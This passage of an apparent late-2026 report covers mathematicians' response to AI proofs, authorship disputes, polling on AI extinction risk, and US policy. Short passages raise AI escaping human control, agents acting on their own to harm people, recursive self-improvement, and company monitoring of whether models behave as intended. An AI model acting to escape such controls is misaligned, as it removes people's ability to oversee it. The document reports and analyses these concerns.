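Mathematicians had organised over credit before the Navier–Stokes result. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. According to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, the declaration's main complaints were that AI companies use published research without consent, bypass peer review and weaken the system of attribution. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, welcomed honest use of AI as a research assistant, but said that most of what was going on was "a total mess where science itself is under attack", according to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. More than 2,100 mathematicians signed within about nine days, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It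 Adapts to AI*, and the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,487.

The declaration reserves authorship for humans. Some mathematicians refused to sign because they thought an AI that produces a valid proof can deserve to be its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the human-only rule as a political position, not as a consequence of the concept of an author. This seems right, because the usual concept gives odd results. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, imagines a researcher who writes a paper with a student by email, then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and returning its answers. The student should be removed as an author, but it would feel strange for the researcher to publish the paper alone. Companies also lack a common rule. Quanta Magazine's November article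 *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Meanwhile, many more mathematicians began to disclose that they use AI. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share of new papers doing so rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% of papers, or about a quarter of those that mentioned AI, credited it with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to the same Quanta article.

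These figures count only the AI use that authors disclose, so they could rise even if actual use stayed the same. If authors had used AI in half of all papers throughout the period, an increase from 8% to 50% in the share of users who disclosed it would be enough to raise the overall rate from 4% to 25%. Pressure to disclose certainly grew. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read every new paper in two areas of mathematics for a week in September and wrote to some authors about their responsibility to report their methods. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, called for journals and conferences to require detailed statements. In other sciences, authors have often not disclosed their AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 papers in which authors disclosed using AI writing tools in only one in 40 of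 the papers where such use was suspected. Greater use and greater honesty probably both raised disclosure in mathematics, but the figures can't show how much each contributed.

### When breakthroughs become ordinary

AI has disrupted publishing even more visibly in theoretical computer science, where researchers also prove theorems. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee said it did so because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and named, and an author must explain each one in a video. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

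The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the 800 or so at recent editions, even though the rules limited how many papers each person could submit and exposed anyone who submitted poor ones to embarrassment. The video responds directly to the medallists' problem, since a proof no longer shows that its author understands it. Lance Fortnow's November post *How Will We Judge?* describes a similar proposal for hiring from a group of theory faculty, who want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well the candidate understands them.

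Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist with a widely read blog, described in November how quickly such results had come to seem normal. That month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm that researchers had sought for decades, for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Aaronson wrote that using AI in this way is now standard. Another AI-assisted paper, by Yupan Liu on quantum proofs, would have been one of the top results of 2025, but Aaronson had almost forgotten it within days.

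Aaronson's forgetfulness suggests that later breakthroughs attract less attention than the first, even if they are harder. It doesn't mean that the results were unimportant, since people who have already accepted that AI can do research have no reason to be surprised when it does more.

### Conitzer's case against starting

In November 2026, Vincent Conitzer, also a computer scientist, wrote about the danger to society. Conitzer recalls a 2017 meeting at which academics avoided speculating about an intelligence explosion because they were wary after the field's past broken promises. By 2026, Conitzer found it hard to name a task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do soon.

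In a small experiment, Conitzer also gave an AI a single prompt asking it to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did so without further help, and then improved the model when asked. The result was poor, as one would expect with so little computing power. The experiment shows that AI can carry out many of the steps in building another AI, but not that it can invent a better design, and Conitzer doesn't claim more than that.

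Conitzer's main argument is that nobody knows what to prepare for. Recursive self-improvement might fizzle out. If it doesn't, Conitzer distinguishes three levels of outcome:

- A much stronger version of today's AI, which breaks into computers and proves theorems with ease but stays mostly in the digital world.
- AI that also acts directly in the physical world, for instance by running factories that build robots, but reasons in ways people can follow.
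- AI that thinks in concepts people can't grasp. Even if it wanted our opinion, asking us would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

A precaution that suits one level may be useless at another. Better cybersecurity would help with the first level, but would do little about an AI whose plans nobody can understand. Some safety researchers hope to have AI do the work of keeping later AI aligned with human interests. Conitzer answers that building that AI would then be the last alignment work humans do, and doubts that they can do it well while they are so unsure what they are guarding against. Conitzer therefore wants a clearer understanding of the possible outcomes before anyone starts the process. Conitzer gives no date and no probability of disaster. The argument for waiting is persuasive if waiting would improve our understanding.

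To explain why companies might start the process anyway, Conitzer models the decision as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both players. If both start and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2*r*. When *r* is 3/4, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, because the benefit of 1 is greater than the 3/4 in expected damage that starting adds for that player. But if both start, each gets −1/2, which is worse than the 0 they get if neither starts. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that people often use to describe the AI race.

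The game changes if a second project adds no risk, perhaps because self-improving AI either always ends in catastrophe or never does. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Either neighbour's candles could burn down the whole house, so neither would light any if the other didn't. But if one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer's payoffs lead to the following outcomes.

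| Damage *r* | If the risks add up | If a second project adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| 3/4 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

An agreement to slow down needs penalties if the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side gains by cheating. In the flammable house, each side wants to hold back as long as the other does, so reliable inspection might be enough. The company employees asked for something close to that in July.

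However, the game assumes that both players agree about the risk. If one neighbour thinks *r* is only 1/4, that neighbour will light candles regardless, and the other, who thinks *r* is 3/2, then does best to light them too. So one optimist is enough to start the race, and inspection alone wouldn't stop it.

### Other disciplines and religious leaders

Some scholars in other fields have raised the same question of credit as the mathematicians, but as individuals rather than on behalf of a profession. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, published in a genetics journal, Pennock (2026) argues that AI can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible, and that "scientist" is the wrong word for it. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) presents an article by So Yeon Kim of Berkeley that defends human authorship in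 copyright. Neither piece is about when more powerful AI will arrive.

Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that four theoretical physicists published a paper in February 2026 with an OpenAI manager as co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT. Abrishami found in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of new biology papers acknowledge using language models. That shows biologists are familiar with AI, but not whether it worries them.

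Religious leaders have spoken more about society than about their own work. Some signed the October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI was one reason for his choice of name. Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution with a letter on the rights of workers, and the new pope saw AI as part of another industrial revolution that would challenge human dignity, justice and labour. He gave no date for this change. The economists made the same comparison a year later and said the change might come within ten years.

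### Does first-hand experience change minds?

In June, the Leiden Declaration told policymakers "Don't believe the hype", according to The Next Web. By September, two of its best-known supporters, Tao and Peter Scholze, were among those declaring that AI could solve major problems. This seems to fit the idea that scholars take AI seriously once it succeeds at their own work, which they can judge better than any benchmark. But Tao and Scholze may not have changed their minds, since someone can distrust a company's marketing and still accept its proofs.

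Gowers leads a group at Cambridge that has tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how humans do it. Gowers says language models then learned to prove such theorems without any of the group's insights, which removed one of the main reasons for its work. The group had always known this might happen, but the speed surprised them and changed their view of how soon AI could do mathematics.

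Other mathematicians have accepted AI's abilities without drawing wider conclusions. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the medallists' declaration, had written two weeks earlier that the best models were far better than him at many mathematical tasks. But in *Care for a little more AI?* (Duminil-Copin, 2026), he declined to predict what AI would do next and didn't feel qualified to discuss its dangers to society. His caution is reasonable, because seeing AI prove a theorem gives a mathematician strong evidence about its ability to prove theorems, weak evidence about whether it will soon do other jobs, and almost no evidence about whether anyone can control it. Similarly, surveys of AI researchers found that their timelines shortened between 2022 and 2023 but their worry about extinction didn't grow.

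Concern does not always begin with AI's success in a scholar's own field. Daron Acemoglu, an economist, became more worried about disruption partly because of AI's progress in mathematics. Conitzer has seen AI come up with new research ideas in his own area of economic theory, but he was already complaining in 2016 that AI received too little philosophical scrutiny. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026) is by a mathematician who volunteers for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Nguyen has seen the same proofs but regards them as another chapter in the history of mathematics. In July, one new Fields medallist left academia for OpenAI on the day of the award.

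The timing of events makes the idea even harder to test. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof on the same day that Jacob Coxon's resignation started a worldwide argument about extinction, so a mathematician who became more worried that week could have been reacting to either. A proper test would require asking scholars about their timelines and fears before and after AI succeeded in their field, and asking scholars in fields where it hadn't the same questions. *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2026) is a small start, as it gives one mathematician's assessment from August 2026 and links to a similar one from a year earlier. But both are about how useful AI is for Pixton's research, and Pixton explicitly makes no predictions in the newer one.

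## What does the public believe, and how firmly?

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series of results.

| Year | More concerned | Equally | More excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50–64 |
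|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023. The total has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and differences that small could be due to chance. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for its June 2026 survey of 3,488 people. ChatGPT became popular and the two famous open letters appeared around the time of the jump, but the survey question doesn't show what worried people.

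Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, but it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%.

Pew's question compares two feelings, so it can miss changes in how strong they are. If Marek was slightly uneasy about AI in 2023 and is terrified of it now, he gives the same answer both times. Other questions do show opinion souring shortly before September 2026:

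- The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), which reports a Quinnipiac poll.
- On education, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 54% to 64% over the same period, as the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show.
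- In a separate survey by Gallup and Bentley University, nearly 40% thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, Semafor reports. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had improved for two years before this.
- The share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

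### The polls of September 2026

Soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, pollsters began asking Americans about his warning. In one of the first polls, for Politico, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

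In the Quinnipiac poll published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The same respondents were optimistic about AI's scientific advances, and wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

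The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation.

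Many people took the warnings seriously without trusting the companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. These views are compatible, since people can think an executive is honest about a danger without trusting that executive to manage it.

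A CNN poll found more concern about AI than a Pew poll three months earlier, but the difference may come from the answer options. WKIP's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026), a radio station's 24 September summary of the CNN poll, reports that 75% were concerned about AI's growth and 25% were hopeful. In Pew's poll, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 37% were "equally concerned and excited". CNN's two figures add up to 100%, so it apparently offered no middle answer. If CNN had made Pew's middle group choose and about six in ten of them had picked "concerned", the total would have been about 75% without anyone changing their mind.

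### How much of the worry was new?

The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll and 53% in September. This is the only question in these polls that Quinnipiac is known to have asked in the same form earlier in the year. It only partly tests whether concern has grown, because someone newly afraid of extinction in 2030 might still find AI useful at work.

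Views on the speed of AI development were also similar before September, although pollsters worded the question slightly differently. In a Fox News poll from January 2026, 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, 33% thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% thought it was too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The 64% in late September is between those two results.

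Fear of extinction was already widespread a year earlier. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Whether worry has grown since then depends on which answers we compare. Politico's September figure of 63% is ten points higher, but it includes people who saw a "moderate risk", an answer people may choose more readily than "somewhat likely". If we count only those who saw a significant risk or near certainty, Politico's figure is 37%, and worry appears to have fallen.

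The best long-term comparison comes from the polling company YouGov, which has asked about AI causing the end of humanity since 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The increase among liberals took place over three years, so some of it probably came before Coxon's posts.

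Most of the people who told pollsters in September that they feared for humanity would therefore probably have said so in 2025. Their worry may still have grown, but Quinnipiac has no earlier figure to compare with the 38% who were very concerned. Interviewing the same people again would be a better test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania had interviewed 1,241 Americans about AI twice by July, first in February and March and again in the summer, so a third round could show how many changed their minds after September.

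### Other countries

British adults were about as worried about AI in December 2025 as Americans were nine months later. YouGov asked 1,287 British adults whether they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, and 75% said yes. Quinnipiac's later figure for Americans was 73%. The British were less likely to be very concerned, at 29% compared with 38%, which may reflect differences in date, country or wording.

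Neither country is typical of the world. Ipsos asks people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and, separately, whether they make them excited. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports averages of 50% nervous and 51% excited. In Britain, 62% were nervous and only 29% were excited, with excitement down eight points from 2025. Ipsos groups Britain with other anxious English-speaking countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia. Because the questions are separate, the averages could include many people who are both nervous and excited. Pew's question would put many of them in the middle category.

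Australians have recently become more worried about AI. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, up from 52% two years earlier. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 people in which 25% saw a risk of human extinction from AI within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023. This second rise came before the warnings of September 2026, so Coxon's posts could not have contributed to it.

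### A party divide

In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity, but liberals are now more concerned by 17 points. Also in September, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

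But some pollsters find almost no difference between the parties. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents thought AI posed at least some risk to society. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, calls the lack of polarisation on AI "particularly striking" when Americans are divided on almost everything else.

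The wording of the questions explains much of this conflict. Members of both parties agree that AI is risky but disagree about how serious the risk is, so their answers are nearly equal when a question counts any risk at all and differ when it counts only "very serious" risks. Timing may also matter, since the Wisconsin and Annenberg surveys took place before September, when Donald Trump publicly dismissed the fears.

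People may be adjusting their views of AI to match who is in power. In late 2024, under President Biden, 56% of Democrats surveyed by Rutgers were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. Rutgers reports that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. If a new president is enough to change these opinions, many of them are not firmly held. But this explanation is incomplete, because conservatives' concern about extinction from AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. Nearly all the change was among liberals, who may have had other reasons, such as news about AI.

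Republicans and Democrats are both unsure that politicians can deal with AI. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trust neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters think their party is better equipped to handle it.

### How much the wording matters

Depending on the question, anything from a quarter to three-quarters of people appear to fear that AI will destroy humanity.

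| What respondents said | Where and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | US, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | US, September 2026 | 63% |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | US, October 2025 | 53% |
| A significant risk or near certainty that advanced AI could destroy humanity | US, September 2026 | 37% |
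| AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years | Australia, October 2025 | 25% |

Small differences in wording have a large effect on these results. Almost anything "could potentially" threaten human survival, so someone who gives this a 1% chance can truthfully say they are concerned. The Australian question is stricter because it sets a time limit, so someone who expects the danger to arrive in 2060 should answer no. Australians may also be less worried than Americans, but that is unlikely to explain a 48-point gap, since Ipsos counts both among the anxious countries.

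Naming AI in the question may also raise reported concern. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, 41% said yes. Polls about AI usually produce higher figures, even though anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine, as it may have in the AI Impacts survey of researchers.

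Support for a pause depends even more on the alternatives. In summer 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 Americans about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% were in favour and 16% opposed. Verasight introduced the pause as a proposal from "some experts" and gave no argument against it.

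Politico's question gave a reason for each side. In that poll, 48% of respondents said that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said that development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

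These results don't show that support for a pause fell from 67% to 30% in a year. Many people probably want AI companies to be more careful and choose whichever answer comes closest to that. They choose a pause when the only alternative is full speed, but prefer slowing down when that is an option. The polls are good evidence that few Americans want AI developed as fast as possible, but they don't establish that a majority wants it stopped.

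Most voters favor caution on AI when the question describes it attractively. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages potential risks, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The question didn't mention any particular restriction, so voters who chose caution might still oppose one.

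### Polls paid for by campaigners

Groups that want AI regulated also commission polls, and journalists often report these alongside independent ones. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of these voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 84% agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

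Independent pollsters got similar numbers from similar questions, so the majority that the AI Policy Institute found seems to be real. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of its rivals in technology and so had no obvious reason to make delay look popular.

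A better reason for caution is that the institute asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and some respondents agree with whatever statement they are given. All three statements about control favoured regulation, so this habit would have raised measured support for it each time. When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal. The 59% is still a clear majority, but it is more than twenty points below the institute's figures.

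Polls for two campaign groups can also differ widely on nearly the same subject. In autumn 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence that October. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the method. According to the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or at least not until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This is 18 points lower than the AI Policy Institute's figure, although both organisations would welcome a high number. The eight months between the polls may explain part of the difference, but the Future of Life Institute also let respondents choose from several positions, including development "as quickly as possible", which only 5% wanted.

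Poll sponsors mainly influence which questions get asked. On 9 September, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans. The results appeared the day after Coxon resigned, so most interviews must have taken place before his warning spread, and the support can't have been a reaction to it. However, respondents had only just heard of the bill, so the poll measured their first impression, before opponents had told them about its possible drawbacks.

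### Worry that rarely comes to mind

In October 2025, 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but at the end of the year only about 0.6% named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. People who really expected humanity to end would surely mention it, so many of the 53% must either have meant something much weaker by "likely" or have given their answer little thought before and after the interview.

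Britain shows a similar gap. The Office for National Statistics (2026) asked people in June which issues were important to the country. The cost of living came first at 88%, then the health service at 78% and the economy at 70%. AI wasn't among the top three, even though respondents could choose more than one issue. Six months earlier, three-quarters of British adults had told YouGov that AI could threaten humanity.

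When people consider technology itself, more of them also worry about everyday harms than about extinction. In the YouGov survey that found 41% of Americans concerned about a technology ending the human race, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. AI researchers also rank everyday harms above extinction. In a poll described by RealClearPolling, 29% of respondents said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, ahead of blackouts (24%) and job losses (21%).

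A worry with low salience can still become politically important. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, its pollsters compared AI to abortion. Most Americans had opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but polls didn't show how much damage this would do to the Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. One participant, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, feared that only a crisis would make AI equally important to voters. The September warnings, a smaller test of this idea, brought AI into the evening news, but voters still ranked other issues higher in Gallup's October figures.

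### Worried people who use chatbots

Many people who use AI daily worry about it. In a Rutgers survey, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that Americans were using AI more but viewing it more negatively. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she uses AI to prepare assignments and tests but is deeply concerned about its effects on children.

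These people can sincerely hold some of their fears and still use chatbots. If Nadia stops asking a chatbot for recipes, this does nothing to prevent a future superintelligence from escaping human control, so she can believe in the danger and keep asking. Continued use is stronger evidence of insincerity when the harm is personal. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots, and that they are as likely to say the tools hurt their creativity as help it. Those who report harm could avoid it by stopping. Some may continue because their classmates or employers expect it, but others presumably don't mind the harm very much.

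Heavy use also makes it less plausible that people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. In the Wisconsin survey, 53.3% said they had personally seen an AI make something up, and about three-quarters knew that AI can be wrong even when it sounds certain. Opinions about such errors rest on experience and are probably quite stable. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so opinions about it depend more on whom people believe and could change if a trusted politician or scientist changed their position.

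### When does the public expect powerful AI?

Pollsters ask about worry far more often than about dates. Our World in Data points out that long, comparable series on any AI question are rare. In one of the few, YouGov asks Americans whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, so a person who expects this in 2028 can give the same answer as one who expects it in 2128. In a more relevant poll from the Future of Life Institute, around half of respondents expected advanced AI to be developed quickly, although few of them wanted that.

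The most precise dates come from panels that don't represent the public well. LEAP's public group expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2037, years later than the experts did. But in the economists' survey, members of the public gave the rapid scenario for 2030 a slightly higher probability than the economists did. It is therefore hard to say whether ordinary people expect faster or slower progress than specialists.

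Questions about jobs are indirect evidence of how soon the public expects advanced AI. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Taken literally, that implies a short timeline for AI that can do much of a junior employee's work. However, the prediction was only that AI "could" do this, and people may be more willing to agree with someone else's prediction than to make it themselves.

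Two American surveys suggest that many respondents pay little attention to the time period in a question. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, nearly 80% expected it to do so over the next ten. The percentage should be lower for the shorter period, unless some people think that jobs will disappear and then come back. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 14% chose, and this could explain the difference. But if so, that option affected the result more than the extra decade did, and both figures are weak evidence of when people expect job losses.

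People also disagree about what AI can already do. In an Economist/YouGov poll from late May 2026, 48% of adults under 45 thought AI was at least as good as humans at reasoning and thinking, and 38% thought it was worse. Among older adults, 31% thought it was at least as good and 47% thought it was worse (YouGov, 2026). Within four months of the poll, OpenAI's model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, but someone who has only seen a chatbot make things up may still reasonably doubt that it can think.

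Expecting rapid change does not fully explain the public's worry about AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, Americans aged 65 and over were the age group most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 59%, but the least likely to think it would reduce the number of jobs.

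## How have policymakers and election campaigns responded?

In March 2026, 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. That spring, only 5% of foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, believed that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. The experts' main concerns were job losses, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture by powerful AI companies, according to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

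CFR emailed its survey to its own members and those of partner institutes abroad, and received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June, 237 of them complete. Of those who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. While 73% considered themselves familiar with international relations, only 39% were familiar with the technical side of AI by their own account. The results therefore mostly reflect the views of the American foreign policy establishment.

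More than 80% of respondents expected countries' AI rules in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent. They disagreed about how many actors will be able to build the most advanced systems, with 46% expecting two or three, 54% expecting dozens, and few expecting a number in between. These answers are weak evidence about AI timelines, because the survey asked about "frontier" AI, meaning whatever is most advanced at the time. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2035 and someone who expects slightly better chatbots could give the same answers.

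More than 70% of respondents thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. The shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, says that more than 70% consider an accident the "most likely trigger for change". That overstates the result, because respondents can think an accident would help without thinking it is the most likely cause of reform.

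The national security specialists surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) blame officials' lack of expertise. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, they describe policymakers as dependent on industry and "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Many had government experience, including 47% in the Defense Department and 17% in Congress or its support agencies, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*.

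### The White House and its accord

For most of 2026, the Trump administration described AI as an opportunity and a competition. At a summit in New Delhi in February, its science adviser Michael Kratsios said Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to shift the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Kratsios also rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

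The US government was already taking some precautions before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier AI systems. The framework was still confidential when campaigners, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asked Trump to publish it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June order on AI as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect infrastructure and keep the United States in the lead.

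On 8 September, two days after OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea. "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause," he said. Axios reports he added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

Three weeks later, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of protection that the companies agreed to set up:

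- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity.
- An internal team that checks these controls.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

A company could do all four and still develop AI as fast as it can, so none of this contradicts Bessent. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

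The accord set no deadlines. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed the first deadlines with the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
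| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies must hire auditors by a fixed date, but the audits have no deadline. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table before anyone outside it had reached a conclusion about its models.

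Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the accord's title doesn't show that the US government now expects superintelligence. On the day of the signing, he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term, a change that The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes as a rebranding. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. In federal documents, the term now covers even an AI spam filter. Official mentions of it will therefore jump after September 2026 even if no official's AI timeline has changed.

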